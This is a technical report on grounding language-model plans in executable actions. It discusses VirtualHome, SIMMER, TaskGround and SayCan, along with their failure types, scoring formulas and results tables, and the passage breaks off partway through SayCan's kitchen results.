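# Grounding Language-Model Plans in Physical and Software Environments

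## What it means for a plan to be grounded

Grounding a plan means tying its words to the objects, states and possible actions of the environment where a robot or program will carry it out. The problem is older than large language models, but they made it pressing. Trained on very large amounts of text to continue a passage, these models can write out the steps of almost any everyday task. By 2022, robotics researchers were using them as planners. A person states a task in ordinary words, the model writes the steps, and a machine executes them. But the model learned from text about kitchens in general, and the robot works in a particular kitchen, with certain objects and a short list of actions its arm can perform.

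The usual example is a spilled drink. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced SayCan, a system in which a language model chooses steps for a wheeled, one-armed robot in an office kitchen. They began with the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?" *Towards Helpful Robots*, Google Research's summary of the project for general readers, reports that GPT-3 replied "You could try using a vacuum cleaner." The robot had no vacuum cleaner and could not have used one. Google's *Making robots more helpful with language* adds that a vacuum is generally a bad idea on a liquid spill, so the advice would have been doubtful even for a robot that could follow it.

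### The terms

A plan is a sequence of steps that should accomplish a task. For the spill, SayCan's robot could find a sponge, pick it up and bring it to the person who asked. The environment is whatever the plan acts on, such as a room, a simulator, a website or a computer desktop, and at any moment it is in some state. *Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024), a benchmark for household planning, writes a state as a list of objects together with facts about them that are either true or false, such as is-open(cabinet1) or is-on(rag0, window3). It writes an action as a name plus the objects the action applies to, as in soak(rag0). A transition function M gives the state M(s, a) that follows when an agent takes action a in state s.

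An admissible action is one that the environment or the robot accepts as a command. For SayCan's robot, the admissible actions are its skills, which are short behaviors the robot already has, each with a text label such as "pick up the sponge". Each skill is carried out by a policy, which is anything that maps observations to actions, whether a trained network or a hand-written program. SayCan's policies take in camera images and output movements of the arm, the gripper and the wheeled base. "Pick up the sponge" is therefore one action for the planner but many small ones for the policy, so which actions are admissible depends on the level of control being described. The same is true in software, where an agent with a ready-made function for submitting a form can do it in one command, while an agent with only a mouse and keyboard needs a series of clicks and keystrokes.

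A precondition is something that must be true before an action can be carried out. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of cooking plans, follows a convention from automated planning and defines every action by its arguments, preconditions and effects. For example, to grab an object, the agent must have empty hands and the object must be grabbable. The effect is that the agent holds the object.

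A plan is executable if every step can be read as an admissible action and has its preconditions met. For a starting state s₀ and steps a₁ to aₙ, each step aᵢ must be admissible, and its preconditions must hold in sᵢ₋₁, the state left by the earlier steps. The environment then moves to sᵢ = M(sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ). The steps cannot be checked in isolation, because each one changes the conditions for the next.

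A plan is correct if carrying it out would accomplish the task, which is separate from whether it can be executed. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with two cases. A program that makes an agent wander around a house is highly executable but mostly incorrect. Instructions that a person writes in ordinary language are probably correct, but a simulator may be unable to run them because people leave out steps like opening the fridge before taking something from it.

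Researchers measure a plan's correctness in different ways. Huang and colleagues asked human raters whether the written steps would complete the task, because household tasks are open-ended and have many good solutions. Li and colleagues wrote the goal as a logical formula and tested it against the states and actions that resulted from execution. Their formula can include actions that don't change the final state, such as touching the cat in the task "pet the cat". The same plan may pass one test and fail the other, because a rater can fill in a missing step without noticing and a simulator can't. In work with real robots, Ahn and colleagues had raters judge separately whether the chosen skills were right for the instruction and whether the robot achieved the task.

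An agent runs open loop when it carries out a fixed plan without observing the results, and closed loop when it observes after each step and revises the plan. If an open-loop robot drops a sponge while crossing the kitchen, it arrives with an empty gripper and proceeds to the next step. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) criticized earlier language-model planners for assuming that every step would succeed.

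### Four ways for a plan to fail

A plan may contain a step that is not an admissible action. A robot that can only pick up and place objects, open drawers and drive around has no command for vacuuming, whatever the state of the kitchen. Similarly, a software agent that can only click and type cannot carry out a step that requires dragging a file onto a page. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) counts both these limits of the action space and commands with invalid arguments as tool failures.

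A step may be admissible but have an unmet precondition. In a household, "grab milk" is a valid command, but it cannot succeed while the milk is in a closed fridge. In software, a button may stay disabled until the user ticks a box. Playwright, a library for controlling web browsers, makes such preconditions explicit. According to Playwright's *Auto-waiting*, the library clicks only after it has found exactly one matching element and confirmed that the element is visible, stationary, enabled and uncovered. If these conditions are not met within a time limit, the command ends in an error.

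A plan may also be wrong about the scene. *HEAL* (2025), a study of household agents, examines plans that name objects absent from the room, which can send a robot looking for something that does not exist. One of its tests removes an object that the task requires. On a computer, a plan might similarly rely on a menu entry the program does not have, or ignore an error message on the screen. A plan can also become wrong about the scene while the agent is carrying it out. *ElderBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone agents, lists as a typical failure an agent that keeps following its original plan after the screen has stopped matching it. That agent ran closed loop, so receiving new observations does not guarantee that an agent will revise its plan.

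Finally, the agent can choose the right step but fail to carry it out. A robot may reach for the correct sponge but fail to grasp it, or a screen agent may pick the correct button but click a few pixels to the side. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) uses "grounding error" only for the missed click, where the intended target and the type of action are both correct. Research on screen agents often uses "grounding" in roughly this narrow sense, to mean finding and hitting the right element. In robotics, and in the rest of this report, the term has a wider sense that covers all four failures.

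The same line of a plan can be a different kind of error depending on what the model was given. Suppose a plan tells the robot to take milk from a closed fridge. If the model had received a description that listed the fridge as closed, it left out a necessary step. If it had received no description, it guessed wrongly about the scene. Because one mistake also tends to cause others, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* assigns each failed run to the earliest error that made failure inevitable, even when a later one is easier to see.

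A plan can also fail because of geometry. *Prime the search* (2025), a study of robot planning among obstacles, distinguishes a plan that puts a plate behind a closed door from one that sounds feasible but turns out not to be when the software calculates exact positions and motions. The second kind of failure can reasonably be treated as an unmet precondition that nobody wrote down, such as enough free space for the arm.

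The four failures also differ in when they can be detected. *Subtle Risks, Critical Failures* (2025) checks a written plan in a fixed order: whether the action is defined, whether its objects are of the right type, and whether its preconditions hold at that point. A program can do all of this before anything moves, if its record of the state is accurate. Detecting an error about the scene requires observing the scene, and a missed grasp can be detected only once the grasp is attempted.

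Some plans avoid all four failures and are still incorrect. Lu and colleagues describe an agent that forgets the baking powder in a cake. The mixing and baking steps run without errors, but the cake does not rise. They call this a latent failure, a term from safety engineering, and single out irreversible cases, such as making salad on an unwashed cutting board that held raw chicken. Closed-loop operation gives limited protection here because nothing goes visibly wrong when a correction would still help.

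### Four explanations

Naming a failure leaves its cause unexplained. The model may have suggested the vacuum cleaner because it had no information about the robot, because the setup allowed free-text answers instead of requiring a choice from a list, or because its training text describes people cleaning up spills and rarely mentions robots. The cause could also be a property of language models that would remain after all of these problems were fixed. Each explanation leads to a prediction that an experiment can test.

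| Explanation | Why the plan fails | What should happen if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | At run time, nobody told the model what is in the scene or what the agent can do | Telling the model the state helps at once, without retraining |
| Interface | The tools for observing and acting suit the model or the task badly | The same model improves with other tools |
| Coverage | The training data held too little about such environments, actions and outcomes | Failures shrink with relevant data, and cluster on unfamiliar robot bodies and programs |
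| Deeper limit | The plan fails for a reason that more data of the same kind would not remove | Failures survive all three changes |

Missing information is the easiest of these explanations to test, since it takes only a few added lines of text or a camera image. It is also the one to rule out before drawing any conclusion about what a model can do. Huang and colleagues gave their household planner no observations of the house, so its failures are weak evidence about how the same model would plan if it had them.

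An experimenter can test the interface explanation by keeping the model and the task fixed and changing the harness, the software that gives the model observations, tools and a way to act. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) comes close to this design by examining failures separately for agents that operate a screen and agents that use commands, but its error analysis draws on a different model for each. Even with a single model, the comparison is hard to control. A command that lists the files in a folder is both a new tool and a new source of information, so either explanation might account for an improvement unless both versions of the agent can learn the same facts.

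Coverage concerns what was in the model's training data. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) gives the general premise that a model's capability is limited by its training data, which doesn't include events after training. The prediction about clustering is the more useful of the two in practice, because outsiders can rarely retrain a large model but can always test it on something unfamiliar. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) compares phone agents on everyday tasks involving text messages, maps and contacts, using both the apps in an existing benchmark and new ones. An agent with a general grasp of the tasks should perform nearly as well in the new apps.

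A large amount of text does not guarantee coverage, because all of it can omit the same important detail. Li and colleagues give the example of serving a meal. People say "put the chicken on the table" without mentioning the plate, so a robot that follows the sentence literally will put the chicken directly on the table. Another million sentences like that would repeat the omission, but recordings of people serving food would show the plate. This is why the prediction refers to relevant data.

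A deeper limit is harder to establish because the evidence for it comes by elimination. Someone who claims one has to show that failures persist despite a full description, good tools and relevant training, and a critic can always reply that the right data has yet to be collected. The phrase "of the same kind" can also cover two different claims, either that text could never be enough but recordings of robots would be, or that no set of recorded examples would be enough. These claims lead to different predictions about a model trained on robot data, and an argument for the narrower claim does not establish the broader one.

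These explanations can all be true at once, and in most real systems several probably are. One problem can also mask another. A full description of the kitchen will help little if the model never learned what follows from the facts in it, so when added information doesn't help, the cause may be a gap in training coverage rather than a deeper limit. An agent with poor tools may fail in every program it tries, familiar or not, which hides a gap in its training that better tools would expose. A single change that fails to help is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, and the most informative experiments vary one factor while keeping the others at their best.

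Grounding in this practical sense means that a plan works where someone tries to carry it out. Philosophers also use the word for the symbol grounding problem, which asks whether a model's words refer to anything or only connect to other words. Answering one question does not settle the other. An elevator controller, for example, almost always matches the label "3" to the third floor, but few people would say it means anything by the label. Researchers can measure practical grounding by running the plan and checking whether the task gets done. Huang and colleagues write of their household plans that "successful execution of correct action plans directly measures grounding".

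## VirtualHome: household plans that read well but cannot be run

In January 2022, Huang and colleagues reported the first clear measurement of the gap between a sensible plan and a runnable one. They tested whether language models had learned enough about housework from text to plan it without further training. They used VirtualHome, a simulator in which an agent moves around furnished homes and acts through 42 basic commands such as walk, grab, open and switch on. The tasks came from 292 household activities for which crowd workers had written VirtualHome programs. Huang's team set aside 88 tasks for testing and kept the other 204 as a source of examples.

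Each model received one example task name with its steps, then the name of a new task, and continued the text. The team tested GPT-3, Codex (a relative of GPT-3 trained on program code) and several smaller models. To measure executability, they checked every plan in seven simulated homes. Ten raters judged correctness with a yes or no for each plan.

The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, wrote plans that raters judged correct 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for plans written by people. Only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans were executable, while all of the human plans were. The comparison is imperfect because the crowd workers built their plans in a graphical editor that allowed only VirtualHome's own commands. This kept their syntax valid but prevented them from including any step that the simulator lacked. GPT-3 had no such restriction, which raised its correctness ratings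 but made its plans less likely to be executable.

### A plan for popcorn

GPT-3's plan for "Make popcorn" is typical. The right-hand column compares each step with VirtualHome's list of commands and with the steps before it.

| GPT-3's step | Problem in the simulator |
|---|---|
| 1–3. Walk to kitchen, walk to microwave, open microwave | None |
| 4. Put bag of popcorn in microwave | The agent has not picked up the bag |
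| 5. Close microwave | None |
| 6. Push buttons on microwave | "Push" takes a single object, and the command that starts a microwave is "switch on" |
| 7. Wait for popcorn to pop | There is no command for waiting |
| 8–10. Get a bowl, butter and salt | There is no "get out of" command, and the plan never opens the fridge or the cupboard |
| 11. Pour popcorn into bowl | The popcorn is still inside the closed microwave |
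| 12. Add butter and salt to bowl | There is no "add" command |

A person could easily follow this plan. The crowd worker's plan for the same task is plainer, with no bowl or butter, but VirtualHome can run every step. The agent walks to an object called "food", grabs it, puts it in the microwave, closes the door and switches the microwave on.

Some of GPT-3's errors are only in vocabulary, since "push buttons on microwave" and "switch on microwave" describe the same act. Others are missing steps, such as picking up the bag, and better wording would not fix them.

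### Matching each phrase to a command

Huang and colleagues dealt with the vocabulary problem by adding a second language model as a translator, leaving GPT-3 and Codex unchanged. They first listed 47,522 admissible steps by combining every command with every object it could take. The translator, Sentence-RoBERTa, is a much smaller model that converts phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings. Phrases with similar meanings get similar embeddings, so a program can find the admissible step closest to what the planner wrote.

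At each point in the plan, the planner proposes up to ten phrases for the next step. The program then gives every admissible step *a* a score and picks the highest:

score(*a*) = max over *â* of [ C(f(*â*), f(*a*)) + β · P(*â*) ]

Here *â* is a phrase from the planner, f converts a phrase into its embedding, and C is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. P(*â*) is the average log probability that the planner assigned to the words of the phrase. It is at most zero, and is closer to zero when those probabilities are higher. The weight β was 0.3.

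Suppose the task is to brush teeth and the planner proposes "turn on water", with an average log probability of −0.5, and "get toothbrush", with −0.9 (all numbers here are invented). If the closest admissible step to "turn on water" is "switch on faucet", with a similarity of 0.80, its score is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. If "get toothbrush" matches "grab toothbrush" with a similarity of 0.95, the score is 0.95 − 0.27 = 0.68. The program chooses "grab toothbrush" because its closer match outweighs the lower probability the planner gave "get toothbrush".

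The program adds the matched step to the prompt instead of the original phrase, and the planner then writes the next step. This way, the rest of the plan builds on an action the agent can perform. The program stops when the best score falls below a threshold or more than half of the proposed phrases are empty.

The researchers also replaced the fixed example in the prompt with whichever of their 204 examples was most similar to the requested task. Without a relevant example, a planner asked to order pizza may tell the agent to find a pizza shop online and check out, but the closest actions VirtualHome supports are walking to a computer, switching it on and typing.

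All three changes contributed. With the full method, 78.6% of Codex's plans were executable. That fell to 31.5% without the matching, 50.9% with a fixed example, and 55.2% when the program translated the plan only after the planner had finished it.

The score compares phrases and takes no account of the state of the home. "Grab milk" gets the same score whether the fridge is open or closed. Matching can therefore turn free text into valid commands, but it can help with preconditions only indirectly, through the example and the earlier steps in the prompt. (SayCan, published a few months later, added an estimate of whether the robot could carry out each step.)

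### More executable, less correct

The study's best-known result, a rise in executability from 18% to 79%, is for the 12-billion-parameter version of Codex. GPT-3's executability rose even more, from 7.8% to 73.1%. For both models, the raters liked the new plans less.

| Source of the plans | Executable | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters), free text | 39.4% | 29.3% |
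| Codex (12 billion), free text | 18.1% | 64.9% |
| Codex (12 billion), matched to commands | 78.6% | 54.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), free text | 7.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion), matched to commands | 73.1% | 66.1% |
| GPT-3 (13 billion), free text | 25.9% | 49.4% |
| GPT-3 (13 billion), fine-tuned on VirtualHome programs | 66.1% | 64.9% |
| People | 100% | 70.1% |

Correctness drops by 10 and 12 points, but the standard errors on these scores are about 5 to 8 points, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain. The plans show its causes. The matched version of the popcorn plan consists of walking to the kitchen, walking to the microwave, finding it and opening it. Every step is possible, but the plan ends before any popcorn is made. Huang and colleagues found that many plans ended early like this, partly because VirtualHome lacked an action or object that the task needed, so nothing on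 the list was similar enough. The translator also did badly with phrases that combined several actions, such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste".

The sample plans point to another cause. For brushing teeth, the matched version of GPT-3 produced a plan to find the toothbrush, turn to it, point at it and wash it. It produced the same four commands for putting on shoes, picking up toys and emptying pockets into a bowl. Crowd workers had used this sequence on a towel and a mop, so GPT-3 probably copied it from an example in the prompt. A copied sequence like this will usually run, which raises executability even though the task isn't completed.

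Copying also helps explain why the smaller GPT-2 wrote executable plans more often than GPT-3, 39.4% of the time compared with 7.8%. Huang and colleagues found that most of GPT-2's executable plans ignored the task and repeated the example, which was a valid program for something else. GPT-2's plans were also shorter, averaging about four steps compared with nearly ten for GPT-3, so they had fewer preconditions to violate. The larger models copied less, but they still did it sometimes. When one test task was misspelled as "Tale off shoes", GPT-3 responded with the example plan for reading a novel.

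Executability alone can therefore reward a model for doing the wrong thing. To test whether the plans were grounded, the researchers counted only those that could run and that at least 70% of raters had judged correct. Of the human plans, 65.9% passed. Larger models did somewhat better than smaller ones, but the improvement was small relative to the number of added parameters. Matching helped, but even the matched plans passed far less often than the human ones.

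The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 in the table improved on both executability and correctness after fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, specialized set of data, in this case VirtualHome programs from the example tasks. The trade-off between the two measures can therefore be avoided. It came from translating plans into VirtualHome's commands after a model had generated them in ordinary English. A model that had learned those commands could plan in them from the start.

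The planners never saw the homes, so these results can't show a limit of language models. Huang and colleagues compared their setup to that of the crowd workers, who had written plans by imagining a home. They also ruled out repeated attempts, arguing that trial and error would give the model privileged information about the environment. A plan could refer to only one object of each kind, so a task like stacking two plates beside a cup was impossible. The experiment does support the interface explanation, because the executability of GPT-3's plans rose more than ninefold with no new knowledge of the room and no change to the model.

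### Adding information about the home

*Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models* (Gramopadhye and Szafir, 2022) extended the same method with information about the simulated home. Whenever the planner mentioned an object, the program looked for the closest match among the objects present. It favored objects near those the agent had just used and penalized repeating an action on the same object. The penalty matters when setting a table, where a planner without scene information may put down the same plate several times. The program chose its example by comparing the contents of the homes as well as the names of the tasks.

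Across 100 test tasks, executability rose from 16.4% to 50.8% and correctness from 33.3% to 49.0%. (The paper's abstract reports improvements of 310% and 147%, but the new scores are 3.1 and 1.47 times the baseline, which are increases of 210% and 47%.) Most of the gain in executability came from matching objects to the scene, which by itself raised it to 43.9%.

These percentages are not comparable with those of the original study, because executability here is the share of a plan's steps that ran before something failed, and correctness is the overlap between the changes a plan made to the home and those made by a human-written plan. Plans that do almost nothing also seem to score well above zero on correctness. The smallest version of GPT-2 wrote plans averaging one step, few of which ran, and still scored 33.4%. The baseline's plans, which scored 33.3%, may therefore have achieved almost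 nothing, in which case plans achieved something only with the scene information.

This is good evidence for the missing-information explanation as applied to the whole system. It is weaker evidence about language models, because the planner (GPT2-large, a small model even in 2022) never received a description of the home. The surrounding program used that information to choose an example and rank the planner's output. Gramopadhye and Szafir listed this as a limitation.

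Four years later, *TaskGround* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly by giving newer models a request in everyday language and a complete description of a simulated home, including its rooms, objects, states and spatial relations. Even with this description, GPT-5 succeeded only 45.5% of the time on VirtualHome tasks defined by their end result, and Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run locally, never succeeded.

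These tasks were harder than those of 2022 in one respect, because the requests left a lot unsaid. In one example, a grandmother mentions that rain is coming into her office and asks a robot to get her cup and small table ready. The robot should infer that it needs to close the window, wipe the table and wash the cup. Some failures therefore come from misjudging what the person wanted and have little to do with the physical environment.

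The same study then changed the interface. In the TaskGround system, the model first selects the relevant objects and then writes an ordered list of goals, such as a clean cup on the table. A conventional program adds routine goals from a set of household rules and converts the list into commands, including steps like walking to an object or opening a container. GPT-5's success rate rose to 73.5% and Qwen's to 47.5%. Shortening the description was not enough for several models when they still had to write the commands themselves. A fuller selection of relevant objects sometimes made Qwen's results worse, because it wrote longer plans that ended early when it missed a precondition. Information and interface both mattered, and much of the improvement came from having software handle the preconditions.

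### SIMMER: the same problem in 2026

SIMMER, the cooking benchmark by Lu and colleagues, keeps VirtualHome's plan format but uses a prompt that lists every object in the kitchen with its properties, state and location, and every action with its preconditions and effects. The prompt also includes warnings that the agent can hold only one object at a time and must open a container before taking anything out, so errors on any of these points are not due to missing information.

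The benchmark has 100 recipes from the how-to sites wikiHow and Instructables, and a kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects. A program works through each plan line by line, updating its record of the kitchen and counting every unmet precondition as an immediate failure. It then checks the finished meal and the kitchen for latent failures, such as contaminated food or a stove left on. Lu and colleagues ran six models in March 2026. The table shows how many of each model's 100 plans had at least one failure of each kind. The last column shows the result when a longer prompt told the model to check the state of the kitchen and look for hazards before every step.

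| Model | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible | Any failure, with checking prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 | 76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 | 48 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 | 74 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 | 100 |

The standard is strict because a single mistake anywhere in a plan counts, and the recipes take about 25 steps. A planner that got 95% of steps right, with independent errors, would complete 25 steps without a mistake only 28% of the time. GPT-5.4 avoided immediate failures in 26% of its plans. Scores also depend on the simulator's rules. In 2024, Li and colleagues found that models made fewer execution errors in VirtualHome than in BEHAVIOR, a household simulator with longer tasks and stricter preconditions. Models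 could therefore be much better planners than GPT-3 was and still score low on SIMMER.

The most common immediate failure involved the agent's single hand. Plans had it grab an egg while it was holding a bowl, or slice a lemon without picking up the knife. Plans also failed to account for the state of the kitchen, for instance by opening a fridge that was already open, and used objects in impossible ways, such as pouring a solid. A small share of failures involved objects or actions that did not exist.

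In one plan with latent failures, GPT-5.4 had the agent pick up raw bacon at step 14, then handle bread at step 46 and parmesan at step 53 without washing its hands. The plan also left the stove on. With the checking prompt, GPT-5.4 had the agent handle the bread and parmesan before the bacon and switch off the stove before serving.

Feedback during execution did not solve this problem. GPT-5.4 was also run with ReAct, which alternates reasoning with action, and received an update from the simulator after each step. Its immediate failures fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but its latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. Replanning added actions, which created more chances to contaminate something, and the simulator did not report contamination when it happened.

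The checking prompt produced the largest improvement, but part of the gain for the two strongest models may have come from extra reasoning, because Lu and colleagues also raised GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to high and turned on extended thinking for Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's settings stayed the same, so its drop in immediate failures from 4.88 to 1.66 per plan is better evidence of the prompt's effect. Further tests with GPT-5.4 separated the two parts of the prompt. Instructions to track the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures and left latent ones unchanged, while instructions about safety halved the latent failures. Some of the latent failures may therefore have come from missing information, since the original prompt described the kitchen in full but never mentioned food hygiene.

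### Whether similar failures show a fundamental limit

Lu and colleagues found that the kinds of immediate failure occurred in similar proportions across all six models. They took this to suggest "fundamental LLM limitations rather than model-specific weaknesses". The pattern is evidence against a fault specific to one company's model, but it is much weaker evidence of a fundamental limit, because models with similar training data should also make similar mistakes.

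Models from different companies often make the same mistakes even where nothing physical is involved. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against the 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them. A shared wrong answer on a general-knowledge test does not show that language models cannot learn the right one.

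*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of forecasting, found the same tendency in predictions about real events. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The paper offers three possible reasons: overlapping training data, similar training on human feedback, and a shared transformer architecture. Only the architecture resembles a fundamental limit, and the correlations cannot separate its effect from those of the other two.

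SIMMER's failures fit the coverage explanation at least as well. Recipes come from people with two hands, who can hold a bowl while reaching for an egg, so a model that learned from recipes would tend to make the mistake that was most common. Lu and colleagues explain some of the latent failures in a similar way. Recipes rarely tell the cook to wash an egg before cracking it, so models trained on them leave the step out. The models were also all tested under the same kitchen rules. GPT-5.4 drafted most of these rules and the researchers corrected them by hand, but any remaining rule that departs from ordinary cooking would make every model fail in the same way.

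The number of failures varied much more than their type. Llama averaged 5.44 immediate failures per plan and GPT-5.4 averaged 1.75, and a different prompt removed two-thirds of DeepSeek's. If a strict limit caused the failures, they should not be this easy to reduce. Still, even the best result left 46 of 100 plans with a failure. To find out whether gaps in training coverage explain the remaining failures, researchers would have to train a model on many executed plans for a one-handed cook and see whether the errors disappear. SIMMER tested only prompts and feedback, so the closest evidence is still the small GPT-3 that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned in 2022.

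## SayCan: choosing steps by whether the robot can do them

The phrase matching used with VirtualHome ignored the state of the home. SayCan, which Ahn and colleagues released in April 2022 and updated that August, takes the robot's surroundings into account. Before each step, it gives every skill on a fixed list two scores: the probability, according to a language model, that the skill is the right next step, and an estimate of whether the robot could carry it out from where it is now. The robot then performs the skill with the highest product of the two scores.

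### Scoring a list of skills

A language model usually writes an answer one word or part of a word at a time, assigning a probability to everything that could come next. A program can use these probabilities to calculate how likely a given phrase is as a continuation of the text so far. SayCan does this for the label of every skill. Because it chooses only among these labels, and none of them mentions a vacuum cleaner, the plan can't include one.

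Ahn and colleagues' robot had 551 skills involving 17 objects. In the main kitchen tests, they used only the skills for picking objects up, putting them down and driving to places. They left out drawer skills, because the robot opened drawers too unreliably, and skills like knocking an object over, which rarely belong in a longer task.

The prompt makes the labels plausible continuations by presenting an imaginary conversation in which a person asks questions like "How would you bring me an orange?" and a robot answers with numbered steps that end in "done". In a text-only simulation with 50 instructions, the planner succeeded 10% of the time with no example exchanges in the prompt, 64% with one and 88% with the full set of 17. Much of the failure without examples came from failing to end the plan with "done", since the success rate rose to 52% when the planner did not have to do so.

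For an instruction *i*, a state *s* and a skill π with the label ℓ, SayCan chooses

π* = argmax over π of [ p(ℓ | *i*) · p(c | *s*, ℓ) ]

The first factor is the language model's probability that the label is the right next step for the instruction, given the steps already in the plan. The second is the affordance, the probability that the robot will complete the skill (c) if it starts from state *s*. Multiplying the two gives the probability that attempting the skill will advance the task, assuming that a skill that succeeds advances the task with probability p(ℓ | *i*) and a skill that fails never does.

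Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The numbers here are invented.

| Skill | Language model | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pick up the sponge" | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| "find a sponge" | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |

The language model alone would choose to pick up the sponge, but the affordances give "find a sponge" the higher product, so the robot drives to the sponge first. The program then adds "find a sponge" to the prompt as a step already taken and scores the whole list again. The camera now shows a sponge, so the affordance of picking it up rises. The loop continues until "done" has the highest product. On the project's website, Ahn and colleagues show the robot making the same correction in a real run.

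### What a value function measures

SayCan's affordances come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error, using a reward to measure how well each attempt went. A value function predicts how much reward a policy will collect from a given state onward. For SayCan's skills, an attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed. The expected reward is then the same as the chance of success:

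V(*s*) = 1 · P(success | *s*) + 0 · P(failure | *s*) = P(success | *s*)

If a policy would grasp a can in 8 of 10 attempts from the robot's current position, the value there is 0.8, and it should be close to 0 if no can is in view. A value function trained on this reward therefore estimates what SayCan calls an affordance.

The values were only roughly probabilities. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards that arrive later. With a discount factor of 0.98, for example, success that is certain but 20 movements away has a value of only 0.67. Ahn and colleagues include a discount in their formulation, and they report that they also had to rescale the values because of side effects of training. For picking up objects, they set values of 0.2 or less to 0 and values of 0.5 or more to 1, and scaled the values in between linearly. They found these limits by experiment.

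They set the other affordances by hand. Putting an object down always scored 1, on the grounds that the language model would already choose this step only after one that picked something up. "Done" always scored 0.1, so that it would be chosen when nothing else was feasible. Driving had a score based on distance, with a maximum of 100 meters. (The formula in the paper's appendix always equals 1, apparently because of a misprint. If nearer places are meant to score higher, anything within 5 meters would get at least 0.95.) So in the main tests, only the skills for picking things up had learned affordances. They also gave the robot the locations of objects in advance, so "find a sponge" meant driving to a known position.

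These choices affect the plans because SayCan compares products across different kinds of skill. Multiplying every affordance by the same number would not change the plans, but raising the score of "done" from 0.1 to 0.2 would make the robot stop earlier.

SayCan's learned affordances estimated the chance that a skill such as "pick up the sponge" would succeed under a different policy from the one that moved the arm. The policies that moved the arm were trained by imitation, on 68,000 demonstrations by people controlling the robots remotely and 12,000 successful attempts by earlier policies. The value functions used for the affordances came from reinforcement learning, mostly in a simulator whose images another program had made more realistic. Ahn and colleagues combined the two because the imitation policies succeeded more often, but only reinforcement learning supplied values.

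This mismatch probably does little harm when the question is whether a sponge is in view, since any policy needs one. It matters more when the object is there but hard to grasp. One limitation listed in the paper is that the system can't easily react when a skill fails despite its high value.

### Results in two kitchens

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions, mostly in a mock kitchen where the robots had also learned their skills. Three people rated each plan and each execution, and two of them had to agree. The April version used FLAN, a Google language model with 137 billion parameters and extra training in following instructions. The August version used PaLM, a newer Google model with 540 billion parameters.

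The researchers also tried two ways of planning without affordances. One picked the label with the highest language-model score. The other let the model write freely, then matched each phrase to the nearest label, much as Huang and colleagues had done in VirtualHome.

| Planner | Kitchen | Correct plans | Successful executions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN with affordances | Mock | 70% | 61% |
| FLAN, highest-scoring label | Mock | 38% | not run |
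| FLAN, free text matched to labels | Mock | 43% | not run |
| PaLM with affordances | Mock | 84% | 74% |
| PaLM with affordances | Real | 81% | 60% |
| PaLM, highest-scoring label | Mock | 67% | not run |
| PaLM, free text matched to labels | Mock | 74% | not run |

SayCan's best-known figures, 84% for planning and 74% for execution, come from tests in a mock kitchen. In a working office kitchen, the plans were almost as good, but the robot completed only 60% of the tasks. The higher figures are often taken to describe the real kitchen, partly because Google Research's August 2022 post reported them as the result of placing robots "in a real kitchen setting".

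If every successful execution followed a correct plan, the robot carried out about 88% of its correct plans in the mock kitchen and 74% in the real one. With FLAN, the figure for the mock kitchen was 87%, so the better language model improved the choice of steps but barely changed how well the robot performed them. The drop in the real kitchen fits the coverage explanation if it is applied to the robot's policies, which were trained in the mock kitchen. But the evidence is mixed, because in April the robot had succeeded 65% of the time in both kitchens on a subset of 46 instructions.

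Affordances also helped less as the language model improved. They added 27 percentage points to the better of the two alternatives with FLAN and 10 with PaLM. Google Research's claim that grounding halved the errors compares PaLM-SayCan with the weaker alternative, which got 67% of plans right. Compared with the better one, free text with matching, PaLM-SayCan cut errors from 26% to 16%, or by a little over a third.

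Size alone does not explain why PaLM planned better than FLAN. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM, less than half the size of FLAN, produced correct plans 72% of the time with free text and matching, compared with 43% for FLAN. Neither model had any training on robots, so some of FLAN's failures came from its weakness as a language model, not from a lack of physical experience.

The April results by type of instruction show where the affordances mattered. All of these figures are for FLAN in the mock kitchen.

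| Type of instruction | Number | Correct plans | Successful executions | Correct plans, highest-scoring label | Correct plans, matched free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single skill | 15 | 67% | 67% | 33% | 40% |
| Indirect nouns ("bring me a fruit") | 15 | 60% | 53% | 53% | 40% |
| Indirect verbs ("restock the rice chips") | 15 | 80% | 67% | 53% | 87% |
| Steps spelled out | 15 | 100% | 87% | 20% | 73% |
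| Different starting states | 11 | 64% | 55% | 18% | 0% |
| Requests from crowd workers and kitchen users | 15 | 73% | 67% | 60% | 47% |
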